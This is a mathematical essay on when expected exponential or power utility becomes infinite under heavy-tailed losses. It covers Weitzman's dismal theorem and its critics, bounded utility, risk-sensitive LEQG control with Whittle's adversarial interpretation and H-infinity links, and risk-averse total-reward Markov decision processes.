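Infinite values violate continuity and independence, two of the axioms that usually justify expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent maximises the expectation of some utility function if its preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. An agent that accepts infinite values can still rank any two options consistently, so completeness and transitivity still hold. Continuity requires that if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, then some lottery between $A$ and $C$ is better than $B$. Let $A$ be a sure 100, $B$ a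 sure 50 and $C$ the outcome $-H$. Every lottery that includes $C$ scores minus infinity, so none beats the sure 50, even if $C$ has a probability of $10^{-100}$. Independence requires that mixing $A$ and $B$ in the same proportion with the same third option preserves their order. Mixing each half-and-half with $-H$ makes them tie, because both mixtures score minus infinity. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, accordingly restrict the axiomatic case for expected utility to pairs of utility function and distribution that give a finite expectation.

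It is hard to see how any attitude to catastrophe could justify the agent's veto. Some people think that certain outcomes are infinitely bad, but every loss $H$ can produce is finite. The agent would rather suffer any one of those losses for certain than face $H$, so learning the actual loss is always good news to the agent, however large the loss is.

The objective can still select an option as long as at least one carries no chance of $H$, though that choice may be ruinous. If every option carries some chance of $H$, the objective cannot rank them. This happens easily because the critical parameter of a mixture is the smallest among its components. An agent that gives even a tiny probability to a heavy-tailed model of each option therefore assigns minus infinity to all of them.

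### Power utility and unknown parameters

Economists met the same problem with power utility, their standard choice for consumption. It has the form $U(c) = c^{1-\eta}/(1-\eta)$, where $c$ is consumption and $\eta$ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Writing $c=\exp(Y)$ for $\eta>1$ gives

$$U(c) = -\frac{1}{\eta-1}\exp(-(\eta-1)Y).$$

Power utility of consumption is therefore exponential utility of log-consumption with $a=\eta-1$, and a heavy lower tail in $Y$ makes its expectation minus infinity.

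Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that small changes in the assumed distribution or in the agent's prior information can determine whether expected utility exists (CRRA, or constant relative risk aversion, utility is another name for power utility). Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, describe two of Geweke's examples. If log-consumption has a Student's $t$ distribution instead of a normal one, expected power utility is infinite at every $\eta$ other than 1. Even if log-consumption is normal, the expectation can be infinite for an agent that has to learn the distribution from data.

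The learning example matters more, because the agent never assumes a heavy tail. Suppose $Y$ is normal with known mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected marginal utility of consumption is then

$$E[\exp(-\eta Y)] = \exp(-\eta\mu + \eta^2s^2/2),$$

which is finite. Now suppose the agent doesn't know $s$. It starts with a prior proportional to $s^{-k}$ and updates on $n$ observations, which leaves a posterior density that falls like $s^{-(n+k)}$ for large $s$. To find the expected marginal utility, it must average $\exp(\eta^2s^2/2)$ over this posterior. An exponential of $s^2$ outgrows any power of $s$, so the average is infinite. More data raises the power but cannot change the result.

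Ñíguez and colleagues propose replacing the normal density of log-consumption with a normal density multiplied by a polynomial. This allows more frequent moderate extremes while keeping the moment-generating function finite everywhere. They fitted such densities to 598 months of US consumption growth, whose kurtosis (a measure of extreme observations, equal to 3 for a normal distribution) was about 12. The fitted densities with the most parameters had a kurtosis of about 6. The method avoids Geweke's problem because it assumes a Gaussian far tail, which is lighter than the tail that caused the problem.

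### Weitzman's theorem and its critics

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, credits Geweke with the learning example and extends it beyond the normal distribution. Future log-consumption is $Y=\mu+sZ$, where $Z$ may have almost any distribution, including one with a limited worst case, and $s$ is an unknown scale that loosely represents the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases. Weitzman asks how much consumption people today should give up for one extra sure unit in the future. This amount is proportional to $E[\exp(-\eta Y)]$, which is infinite because the posterior for $s$ still has a power-law tail.

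To obtain a finite price, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption and links it to the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade consumption against a small risk of death. With $\eta=2$ and a value of life of 100 times annual consumption, the floor is about 1% of current consumption, where marginal utility is about 10,000 times today's. If the value of life is 1,000 times annual consumption, the floor is about 0.1% and marginal utility there is a million times today's. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that, for any fixed amount of data, the price grows without limit as the value of life rises and the floor falls. If the floor is known and fixed, however, enough data brings the price close to its true value.

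*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) classifies the many replies, including one from Horowitz and Lange and from Karp that an infinite price applies only to the first small amount of consumption sent to the future. Once people have set aside a sure amount $t$, future consumption can never fall below $t$, and the marginal utility of another unit is finite. The best transfer is then less than everything they have. This argument does not work for an agent with exponential utility over unlimited losses. Its outcomes have no lower bound, so a sure payment only shifts the whole distribution, and the value stays at minus infinity.

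Millner doubts that the escape works for the climate either, because nobody can send consumption to the future with certainty. In his extension, people pay for emission cuts, which change the odds of extreme warming. Suppose the probability density of a temperature rise $T$ falls like $T^{-g}$, and consumption falls like $T^{-\gamma}$. Power utility with $\eta>1$ then has a finite expectation only if

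$$g > 1 + \gamma(\eta-1).$$

With $g=2$, from a simple model of climate feedbacks, and $\gamma=2$, from a widely used economic model, $\eta$ must be below 1.5 to keep the expected value finite. Weitzman's later estimate of $\gamma$, 6.7, lowers the limit to 1.15. Many climate economists use $\eta=2$, which is above both limits. If enough spending on emission cuts raises $g$ past the threshold, any policy that spends less is vetoed. If no amount of spending does, all policies tie.

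Another objection concerns the prior for $s$. Millner notes that the principle of maximum entropy, a common rule for choosing a prior under ignorance, gives an exponential prior here, and he concludes that this makes the predictive tail thin. The tail is thinner than a power law, which is his criterion. But if $Z$ is normal, the price is still infinite, because $\exp(\eta^2s^2/2)$ also outgrows any exponential of $s$. The price is finite only if the posterior falls roughly as fast as a Gaussian in $s$, which is a strong assumption about a poorly known quantity.

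Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem holds only under conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimates how fast the tails fall in three climate-economy models' distributions of the social cost of carbon. Two of the models do not support the theorem, and the third does at low discount rates. Such a test can show whether the theorem's tail fits the losses that the models generate, but not how the tail continues beyond those losses.

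### If losses are bounded

The simplest reply is that no real loss is unlimited. If so, the exponential expectation is finite at every $a$ and the axioms hold again, but the agent's choices may depend almost entirely on where the limit is. With $a=0.01$, the agent would pay about 998,000 to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a million, so doubling the limit roughly doubles what it would pay. Weitzman makes the same objection to simply assuming a limit, but accepts one when solid prior knowledge supports it, for example when a risk affects only a small part of someone's wealth.

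The limit must also apply to the loss that enters the exponential, and a bound on temperature doesn't necessarily bound that loss. In a stylised model that Millner discusses, the warming from a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide cannot exceed a known amount by any given date, however sensitive the climate is. But if consumption reaches zero at a temperature within that bound, log-consumption is minus infinity there, and for $\eta\geq1$ any positive probability of reaching that temperature makes expected power utility minus infinity.

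### If utility is bounded

A more general remedy is to bound the utility function. Millner traces the argument to Menger, who showed in 1934 that every unbounded utility function has its own version of the St. Petersburg gamble. Ikefuji and colleagues state that expected utility is finite for all distributions if and only if utility is bounded. Ranking every conceivable gamble by expected utility therefore requires a bounded utility function. The alternative is to restrict the gambles being ranked. Ikefuji and colleagues take this more flexible approach, requiring only that the utility function suit the distributions in the problem.

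Ikefuji and colleagues argue that Weitzman combined a utility function and a distribution that don't fit together. They keep the heavy tail in log-consumption and replace power utility, in one version with exponential utility. They apply exponential utility to consumption, which is never negative, so $-\exp(-ac)$ stays between $-1$ and 0. With current consumption set to 1, marginal utility is never more than $e^a$ times today's, or about 7.4 times at $a=2$. Power utility has no such bound because it puts log-consumption in the exponent, and log-consumption has no lower limit. Ikefuji and colleagues also develop a procedure for agreeing on the parameters that are hard to know, and they report that the resulting policies are robust to small, reasonable changes in those parameters.

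I would not read this as a defence of exponential utility for losses without a limit.

When losses can be arbitrarily large, a bounded utility function can't be risk-averse everywhere. If an increasing utility function is concave everywhere, it is at least as steep at worse outcomes as at better ones, so utility falls without limit as losses grow. A bounded function has to flatten out, and in that region the agent prefers a gamble between a large loss and an even larger one to the sure average of the two. The agent's choices also depend on its wealth, unlike under exponential utility, where independence from wealth was convenient in sequential problems.

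Bounded utility also means that if one option is strictly better than another, changing both on an event of sufficiently small probability never reverses their ranking, a point Millner takes from Chichilnisky. Suppose utility ranges over an interval of width $R$ and the better option's expected utility is higher by $d$. Changes on an event of probability $\varepsilon$ move each expectation by at most $\varepsilon R$, so the ranking stays the same if $\varepsilon < d/(2R)$. This removes the veto, but the agent then ignores sufficiently unlikely catastrophes when it ranks the two options.

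Millner concludes that even a very distant bound makes the dismal theorem irrelevant to policy choice. That seems too strong, because the probability that an agent can safely ignore shrinks as the range $R$ grows. With a lead of 1, the agent can ignore events with a probability below 1 in 2,000 when $R$ is 1,000, but only those below 1 in 2 billion when $R$ is a billion. Valuation can also depend heavily on the details. In Millner's own calculations, which add a constant to consumption inside a power utility function with $\eta=4$, raising the constant from 0.001 to 1 changes the price of future consumption by a factor of about $10^8$. Above 1, the price is much less sensitive to the constant.

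Social welfare can be unbounded even when each person's utility is bounded. Millner gives each person the utility $-(v+c)^{-\varphi}$, where $c$ is consumption, $v$ is a positive constant and $\varphi$ varies across the population with a gamma distribution of scale $\theta$. A person's utility never falls below $-v^{-\varphi}$. Social welfare is the average of these utilities, which equals minus the moment-generating function of $\varphi$ at $-\ln(v+c)$. For a gamma variable, that function is infinite once $-\ln(v+c)$ reaches $1/\theta$. With $v=0.1$ and $\theta=1$, social welfare is minus infinity whenever consumption is below about 0.27. The most risk-averse people dominate the average, however few they are. A common lower bound on everyone's utility would prevent this, but someone would have to choose its value.

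### If the agent compares outcomes before averaging

The tie between $-H$ and $-H+1$ seems to be an artefact of averaging each option's utility before comparing the options. The agent could instead take the difference in utility in each state of the world and then average the differences. The difference is $(1-\exp(-a))\exp(aH)$, which is positive in every state and has an expectation of plus infinity, so the second option ranks higher. The same method ranks a one-in-a-million chance of losing $H$ above losing $H$ for certain.

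Exponential utility also makes it easy to handle a heavy-tailed background loss $W$ that affects all options equally. If $W$ is independent of the rewards $A$ and $B$, then for each fixed value of $W$ the agent ranks $A-W$ and $B-W$ the same way as $A$ and $B$. It can therefore reasonably drop $W$ from the comparison, which lets it choose between options again in at least some cases where all of them are exposed to a heavy-tailed loss.

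Comparing options by the expected difference in their exponential losses leaves some pairs unranked. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be independent losses with the same heavy-tailed distribution. The positive and negative parts of $\exp(aH_1)-\exp(aH_2)$ both have infinite expectation, so the expected difference is undefined, even if one of the losses is reduced by a payment of 1. The agent could settle that case by comparing probabilities, since the reduced loss is less likely to exceed any given level. But this doesn't help when one loss is more likely to exceed 10 and the other is more likely to exceed 1,000.

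Another rule ranks more pairs by capping all losses at a level $n$ and preferring the option that stays better as $n$ grows. For heavy tails, though, it can bring back the veto. Suppose the first option always brings a loss, with $P(L>x)=x^{-3}$ for $x\geq1$, and the second has a one-in-a-million chance of a loss with $P(L>x)=x^{-2}$. For large $n$, each capped expectation is close to $\exp(an)$ times the probability of reaching the cap, which is $n^{-3}$ for the first option and $10^{-6}n^{-2}$ for the second. The second option is therefore worse once $n$ passes about a million, and a smaller initial probability would only raise that threshold. Millner finds a similar result for climate policy when expected utility is infinite at every level of spending. If he caps the temperature, finds the best policy and then raises the cap, the only possible limit is to spend all present consumption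 on emission cuts.

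## Linear control with quadratic costs

An engineer who wants to keep a system near a target usually penalises the square of the distance. The loss then has a finite $a^*$ even though the noise is normal, as with the squared normal variable earlier. Control theorists call the combination of linear dynamics, normal noise and an exponential of a quadratic cost the linear-exponential-quadratic-Gaussian (LEQG) problem, which Jacobson solved in 1973.

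### One step

An example in *Risk Sensitive Utility*, which follows the probabilist Peter Whittle, shows the whole difficulty in one step. An object is at distance $x$ from its target. A controller chooses $u$, which moves the object to $x-u$, and then normal noise $w$ with mean zero and variance $V$ moves it again. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\left[Ru^2 + S(x-u+w)^2\right],$$

where $R$ is the price of effort and $S$ is the price of ending up away from the target. Averaging over the noise gives

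$$E[\exp(aL)] = \frac{\exp(aRu^2/2)}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\exp\left(\frac{aS}{2}(x-u+w)^2 - \frac{w^2}{2V}\right)dw.$$

For large $w$, the exponent behaves like $\frac12(aS - 1/V)w^2$. If $aSV$ is below 1, the coefficient is negative and the integral is finite. If $aSV$ is above 1, the integrand grows and the integral is infinite. At $aSV=1$ the squared terms cancel and the exponent is at most linear in $w$, so the integral is still infinite. The condition doesn't involve $u$ because the control acts before the noise arrives, so it can move the centre of the distribution but can't change how fast the tail falls.

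When $aSV<1$, completing the square gives the effective cost of any control $u$:

$$\frac12\left[Ru^2 + \frac{S}{1-aSV}(x-u)^2\right] - \frac{1}{2a}\ln(1-aSV).$$

Risk aversion therefore affects the control in the same way as raising the price of displacement from $S$ to $S/(1-aSV)$. The best control is

$$u = \frac{Sx}{S+R-aVSR},$$

and its effective cost is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{RSx^2}{S+R-aVSR} - \frac{1}{2a}\ln(1-aSV).$$

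With $R=S=V=1$, the control simplifies to $x/(2-a)$.

| $a$ | Control from the formula | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | $0.500x$ | $0.250x^2 + 0.500$ |
| 0.5 | $0.667x$ | $0.333x^2 + 0.693$ |
| 0.9 | $0.909x$ | $0.455x^2 + 1.279$ |
| 0.99 | $0.990x$ | $0.495x^2 + 2.326$ |
| 1 | $x$ | infinite |
| 1.5 | $2x$ | infinite |
| 1.9 | $10x$ | infinite |

As $a$ approaches 1, the control tends to $x$, which would put the object exactly on target if there were no noise. The part of the cost that depends on $x$ stays finite. The cost becomes infinite only through the logarithm, which no control can change.

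### The formula outlives the objective

The control formula has its own pole at $a = \frac1V\left(\frac1S+\frac1R\right)$, which is 2 in the example. This pole lies above $1/(SV)$, and between the two values the formula returns a number although every control has infinite cost. At $a=1.5$, for example, it recommends $u=2x$, a large effort that leaves the object on average just as far from the target on the other side. *Risk Sensitive Utility* incorrectly places the breakdown at the pole and states that $aSV<1$ holds automatically below it.

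Computing the logarithm would normally reveal this, since $\ln(1-aSV)$ is undefined when $aSV$ is above 1, but a program can compute the control without it. The lecture notes also print the reciprocal of the factor inside the logarithm, so their cost falls to minus infinity as $a$ approaches 1 instead of rising to plus infinity.

The lecture notes' threshold, the pole at 2, is correct for a controller that sees the noise before acting. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Moehle, 2021) calls such a controller "prescient". In the one-step example, it would choose $u=(x+w)/2$ and incur a loss of $(x+w)^2/4$. The exponential expectation of that loss is finite for $a$ below 2, and repeating the calculation for general $R$, $S$ and $V$ gives exactly the pole of the formula. Moehle uses the prescient cost only as a lower bound, since no real controller can do better, and a real controller's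 cost can be infinite even when this bound is finite.

### An opponent who chooses the noise

Whittle's name for the point where a risk-averse controller's cost becomes infinite is "neurotic breakdown". In his interpretation, the controller is by then so pessimistic that fear of the noise overrides everything known about its statistics. The pessimism has an exact form. Whittle replaced the random noise by a fictitious opponent who picks $w$ to hurt the controller but pays a penalty for implausible values. In the one-step problem, the controller minimises and the opponent maximises

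$$\frac12\left[Ru^2+S(x-u+w)^2-\frac{w^2}{aV}\right].$$

This works because the integral of the exponential of a concave quadratic equals the exponential's maximum times a constant that doesn't depend on $u$. The control that minimises the integral therefore also minimises the maximum.

With $R=S=V=1$ and $a=0.5$, the controller moves the object by $2x/3$ and the opponent pushes it back by $x/3$. The value of the game is $x^2/3$, which is the effective cost without its logarithmic term. A larger $a$ reduces the opponent's penalty for adding noise. Once $a$ exceeds 1, increasing $w^2$ adds more to the opponent's payoff than the penalty subtracts, so the opponent does best by making $w$ as large as possible.

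The game also explains the numbers the formula gives for $a$ between 1 and 2. At $a=1.5$, the formula pairs $u=2x$ with $w=3x$. Both derivatives are zero there, but given $u=2x$, choosing $w=3x$ minimizes the opponent's payoff, at $x^2$. Choosing $w=0$ gives $2.5x^2$, and a large enough $w$ makes the payoff arbitrarily large. Software that solves for zero derivatives must therefore also check that $w$ maximizes the opponent's payoff.

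At exactly $a=1$, the game and the original problem give different results. If the controller chooses $u=x$, the terms in $w$ cancel and the opponent gets $x^2/2$ whatever $w$ is, while the exponential expectation is already infinite.

A risk-seeking controller treats the noise as a helper instead of an opponent. At $a=0.5$ it moves the object by only $0.4x$ and relies on the noise to supply some of the movement. The expectation $E[\exp(-aL)]$ can't exceed 1 when the loss is non-negative, so the risk-seeking objective never breaks down in this problem. "Euphoria", Whittle's optimistic counterpart to breakdown, requires a cost that includes quadratic rewards.

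Economists interpret the same game as a model of distrust. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* presents a 1999 model by Hansen and colleagues in which a consumer doubts the probability model for future income. A "malevolent" second agent shifts the mean of each income shock and incurs a quadratic penalty, which is a special case of the entropy penalty that applies to exponential utility in general. The consumer's decision rule is the same whether the motive is risk aversion or distrust. It may also not be possible to infer the strength of the motive from saving, because over a range of parameters a more cautious but less patient consumer saves exactly as much as one with no extra caution.

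### Many steps

With several steps, the controller can solve the problem backwards from the end. Let the state follow $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, and let the loss be half the sum of $Qx_t^2+Ru_t^2$ over all steps plus $\frac12Q_Tx_T^2$ at the end. The effective cost of the remaining task is always a quadratic, $\frac12(P_tx_t^2+r_t)$. Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* gives the recursion, which for a single state variable starts from $P_T=Q_T$ and $r_T=0$ and repeats four calculations:

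$$\tilde P_{t+1}=\frac{P_{t+1}}{1-aVP_{t+1}},\qquad u_t=-\frac{AB\tilde P_{t+1}}{R+B^2\tilde P_{t+1}}x_t,$$

$$P_t=Q+\frac{A^2R\tilde P_{t+1}}{R+B^2\tilde P_{t+1}},\qquad r_t=r_{t+1}-\frac1a\ln(1-aVP_{t+1}).$$

The first line increases the cost assigned to the next state, as in the one-step problem, and gives the best control for that increased cost. The second line computes the cost of the current state. Before each step, the controller must check that $aVP_{t+1}$ is below 1. If the check fails at any step, every policy has infinite cost. With several state variables, $P$ and $V$ are matrices and the check is that $V^{-1}-aP_{t+1}$ has only positive eigenvalues.

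$P_{t+1}$ is usually larger when more steps remain, because a shock now also causes costs later. A risk parameter that is safe for a short task can therefore be too large for a long one. If $V$, $Q$, $Q_T$ and $R$ all equal 1, with the same simple dynamics as before and a known starting position, then a two-step task has $P_1=(3-a)/(2-a)$, and the condition $aP_1<1$ requires $a<2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.586. At $a=0.8$, the last step has a finite effective cost from every position, but that cost rises so steeply with distance that its exponential has an infinite average over the first shock.

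| Steps | $a^*$ if the controller reacts to shocks | $a^*$ if it fixes all controls in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.121 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.0002 |

In one step the control could not affect the threshold, but over several steps a later control can correct the effect of an earlier shock. A controller that reacts to shocks therefore keeps $a^*$ above 0.5 at every horizon, while for one that ignores them $a^*$ falls to zero as the horizon grows. Roulet, Fazel and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm*, optimise a sequence of controls fixed in advance. Their threshold for the whole horizon is one divided by the product of the noise variance and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that turns a sequence of shocks into a cost. This formula gives the last column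 of the table.

Equivalently, for a fixed $a$ above the limit, there is a longest horizon over which the expectation stays finite. In the example with $a=0.55$, it is finite over two steps but infinite over three. *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012) finds the same effect in continuous time with a quadratic cost only at the end. When the risk parameter is large enough relative to the noise and the control cost, the expectation becomes infinite beyond a certain horizon.

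Roulet and colleagues were mainly interested in nonlinear systems, such as robots. Their algorithm replaces the system with a linear approximation around its current path, solves the resulting control problem, and repeats. If the real system has bounded dynamics, its exponential cost is finite at every $a$. The linear approximation has no such bound, and its exponential cost can still become infinite, so the algorithm needs a limit on $a$ that the real problem doesn't.

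For discounted tasks that never end, economists often use a version by Hansen and Sargent (1995) that applies the same risk parameter at every step and then discounts the effective cost. This avoids the fading risk aversion that Jaquette noticed. The best policy is linear and fixed over time, and *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (2026) checks learned policies against this known solution.

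### Worst-case disturbances

H-infinity control makes no assumption about the probabilities of disturbances. It asks how much damage any sequence of disturbances could do relative to its size. Suppose the system starts at its target. For a given controller, let $\gamma^2$ be the largest possible ratio of $\sum(Qx_t^2+Ru_t^2)$, including the final cost, to $\sum w_t^2/V$. The best controller has the smallest ratio, $\gamma_*^2$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, state the link to exponential utility:

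$$a^*=\frac{1}{\gamma_*^2}.$$

We can explain this with Whittle's opponent, who gains half of the total cost and loses $\frac{1}{2a}\sum w_t^2/V$. If the controller can keep the total cost below $\frac{1}{a}\sum w_t^2/V$, large disturbances never benefit the opponent. If it can't, the opponent can find a sequence of disturbances that gives a net gain and scale it up without limit. In the example with all constants equal to 1, $a^*$ falls to 0.5 for long tasks, so the best controller can guarantee that the total cost is at most twice the total squared disturbance. No controller can guarantee a smaller multiple for tasks of every length.

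The two approaches still differ below the threshold. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) points out that the exponential agent assumes a probability model for the noise and a degree of risk aversion, while H-infinity control considers the worst case. Raising $a$ moves the exponential agent from good average performance towards a good worst-case guarantee. Aiming for the best possible guarantee is probably unwise, because the controller that achieves it can be too sensitive to model errors to use, as Zhang and colleagues note.

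For tasks without end, the objective is usually the effective cost per step, and each fixed controller has its own threshold. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) describes this as an implicit H-infinity constraint: the objective only admits controllers whose worst-case ratio is small enough for the chosen $a$. In the example, a controller that always moves the object a fraction $k$ of the way back, with $k$ between 0 and 1, has

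$$a^*=\frac{k^2}{1+k^2}.$$

The risk-neutral optimum is $k=0.618$, which has a threshold of $a^*=0.276$. An agent with $a=0.4$ therefore assigns this controller an infinite cost. The agent's best choice is $k=0.884$, which has a threshold of 0.439.

The cost of a fixed controller can stay bounded as $a$ approaches its threshold, then jump to infinity. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) gives a formula for the cost per step, which for one state variable and the half-quadratic loss used here is $-\frac{1}{2a}\ln(1-aVP)$, where $P$ is the limit of the recursion under that controller. For $k=0.5$, the cost per step rises from 0.83 near $a=0$ to 1.73 at $a=0.2$ and is infinite just above 0.2, a jump like that of the inverse Gaussian loss. Zhang and colleagues identify this as a serious difference from ordinary quadratic control, where the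 cost rises to infinity as a controller approaches instability, which steers a search algorithm away. Under the exponential objective, a search can step from a controller with a modest cost to one with an infinite cost.

Noise that the controller adds itself can also make the objective infinite. Learning algorithms often randomise their controls to explore, and Lleo and Runggaldier (2025), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem*, let the opponent shift the mean of this exploration noise as well. In the one-step example, normal noise added to $u$ must have variance below $(1-a)/(a(2-a))$, which is 4.7 at $a=0.1$, 0.67 at $a=0.5$ and 0.10 at $a=0.9$. For investment portfolios, Lleo and Runggaldier (2026), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Risk-Sensitive Benchmarked Investment Management with Reinforcement Learning*,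 derive a similar bound, which is tighter for more risk-averse investors, more volatile assets and longer gaps between trades.

### Performance before the breakdown

A moderate risk parameter can protect against high costs. Stanford compares controllers for a chain of connected states with a cost on the last one. Going from risk-neutral control to $a=2$ raises the cost's mean from 0.32 to about 0.39 but lowers its standard deviation from 0.39 to 0.35. The effective cost, evaluated at $a=2$ for both controllers, falls from 1.06 to 0.74.

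Near the threshold, raising $a$ further can worsen both the state error and the control effort. Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints*, simulated 3,000 steps of a system with normal noise and noisy measurements of position. Raising the exponential parameter to about 0.006, in their units, kept the state closer to its target but required more control effort. Beyond 0.006 both the state penalties and the effort increased, and at 0.01, close to the breakdown, both were excessively large. They suggest that the controller had begun to act as if the random noise were an adversary. A finite objective therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible controller, and a designer who picks the largest $a$ that passes the check will probably choose badly.

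### Noise that is not normal

Squaring makes every unbounded tail heavier. A loss proportional to Laplace noise has a positive $a^*$, but a loss proportional to the square of that noise has $a^*=0$, because the probability that the square exceeds $y$ falls only like $\exp(-c\sqrt y)$. A quadratic cost has a finite exponential expectation at some positive $a$ only if the noise has a tail about as light as the normal distribution's.

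With Student's $t$ noise, every control has infinite cost at every positive $a$, over any horizon, because the square of the noise has a power-law tail. The recursion does not reveal this because it uses only the variance of the noise. With five degrees of freedom, the variance is 5/3. For $R=S=1$ and $a=0.5$, the one-step check passes, since $aSV=0.83$, and the formula returns a control of $0.857x$. This control is correct for normal noise with the same variance but has no justification for the $t$ noise.

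Tsiamis and colleagues object that the exponential objective can't be used with heavy-tailed noise, the case where risk aversion matters most. They ran the standard LEQG controller in simulated wind with rare, strong gusts. It was more cautious than the risk-neutral controller but did not account for the shape of the wind's distribution, and the gusts still pushed the system far off target. Their own controller limits the variance of the state cost around its one-step prediction. This only requires the noise to have a finite fourth moment, as Student's $t$ with five degrees of freedom does.

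## Tasks that end at a random time

In the control problems above, a single shock could be arbitrarily large. A loss can also have a finite $a^*$ when each step adds only a small, fixed amount, as long as the number of steps has no limit. For example, when a robot retries a grasp until it succeeds, each failed attempt adds little to the loss, but no number of attempts is certain to be enough.

The usual model is a Markov decision process with an absorbing end state. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states $s$, takes an action $u$, moves to a state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,u)$ and receives a reward $r(s,u,s')$. Once the agent reaches the end state, it stays there and receives no more reward. The outcome $X$ is the undiscounted sum of all rewards. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, study transient processes, in which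 the agent visits each state other than the end state a finite number of times on average under every stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step). The task then ends with probability one and $X$ has a finite mean, but the risk-averse value can still be minus infinity.

### A task with one state

Su and colleagues illustrate this with a single state besides the end state. Each step costs 0.2, including the last, and after each step the task continues with probability 0.9. The task therefore takes 10 steps on average and has a mean cost of 2. (Their proof of the divergence leaves out the cost of the last step, which lowers the mean to 1.8 but does not affect the threshold.)

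A task of exactly $n$ steps has probability $0.1\times0.9^{n-1}$ and a loss of $0.2n$, so

$$E[\exp(aL)] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}0.1\times0.9^{n-1}e^{0.2an} = \frac{0.1e^{0.2a}}{1-0.9e^{0.2a}}.$$

Each extra step multiplies the probability by 0.9 and the exponential by $e^{0.2a}$. The series converges only if the product of these two factors is below 1, which requires

$$a < a^* = \frac{\ln(1/0.9)}{0.2}\approx 0.527.$$

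At $a^*$ itself all the terms are equal, so the sum is infinite there too.

Now suppose that before any step the agent can leave the task by paying a sure 3.

| $a$ | $0.9e^{0.2a}$ | Effective cost of continuing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.900 | 2.00 | continue |
| 0.2 | 0.937 | 2.49 | continue |
| 0.3 | 0.956 | 2.91 | continue |
| 0.4 | 0.975 | 3.66 | leave |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 6.06 | leave |
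| 0.52 | 0.999 | 8.47 | leave |
| 0.6 | 1.015 | infinite | leave |

The agent switches to the exit near $a=0.32$, well before the effective cost of continuing becomes infinite. With the exit, its lowest effective cost is never more than 3. Without the exit, the only policy is to continue, and its effective cost is infinite for $a > 0.527$, even though the chance that the task costs more than 20 is less than 1 in 37,000.

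Even the finite values can depend on very long tasks. Weighting each possible length by its contribution to the expectation gives another geometric distribution, with a continuation probability of $0.9e^{0.2a}$. Its mean is 40 steps at $a=0.4$ and 187 steps at $a=0.5$. Without the weighting, the task lasts at least 40 steps about 1.6% of the time and at least 187 steps about 3 times in a billion.

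A time limit makes the value finite at every $a$, but the value then depends on the limit. At $a=0.53$, just above the threshold, the effective cost is 4.8 with a limit of 100 steps, 9.5 with 1,000 and 21.8 with 10,000. Someone who computed only the 100-step value would have little reason to suspect that the value is infinite without a limit.

The threshold is also sensitive to the continuation probability. At $a=0.5$, raising this probability from 0.9 to 0.905 changes the effective cost from 6.06 to infinity. Suppose an agent has to learn the probability and starts with a uniform prior. After it sees $m$ tasks end, its predicted probability that the next task lasts more than $n$ steps falls only like $n^{-(m+1)}$. This is a power law, so $a^*=0$ however much data the agent has. This happens because the agent cannot rule out a continuation probability very close to 1, just as the agent in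 Geweke's example could not rule out a very large variance. To get a finite value at $a=0.4$, it would have to exclude every continuation probability above 0.923.

Other risk measures can diverge on the same kind of task. One of them applies conditional value-at-risk at each step, averaging over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of what might happen next. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the probability of continuing, the task continues in all of those worst cases, so the agent values it as if it never ended. Su and colleagues use this argument to show that the step-by-step measure can be infinite in a transient process, contrary to an earlier published theorem. Conditional value-at-risk applied once to the total cost is finite in the one-state example, because the total cost has a finite mean.

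### Many states

With several states, a matrix takes the place of the factor $0.9e^{0.2a}$. For a stationary policy that takes action $u$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(u|s)$, define

$$B(s,s') = \sum_u \pi(u|s)\,p(s'|s,u)\exp(-a\,r(s,u,s'))$$

for all states $s$ and $s'$ other than the end state. Each entry is a transition probability weighted by the exponential of its cost. Let $b(s)$ be the corresponding weighted probability of moving from $s$ straight to the end state. The vector $W$ of expectations $E[\exp(-aX)]$, with one entry for each starting state, is then

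$$W = b + Bb + B^2b + \cdots,$$

where the term $B^kb$ covers tasks that end after exactly $k+1$ steps.

For large $k$, the growth of $B^k$ depends on the spectral radius of $B$, which is the largest modulus among its eigenvalues. If the spectral radius is below 1, the series converges to $(I-B)^{-1}b$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Su and colleagues prove that, in a transient process, a stationary policy has a finite value from every state only if the spectral radius of its matrix is below 1. In the one-state example, $B$ is the single number $0.9e^{0.2a}$.

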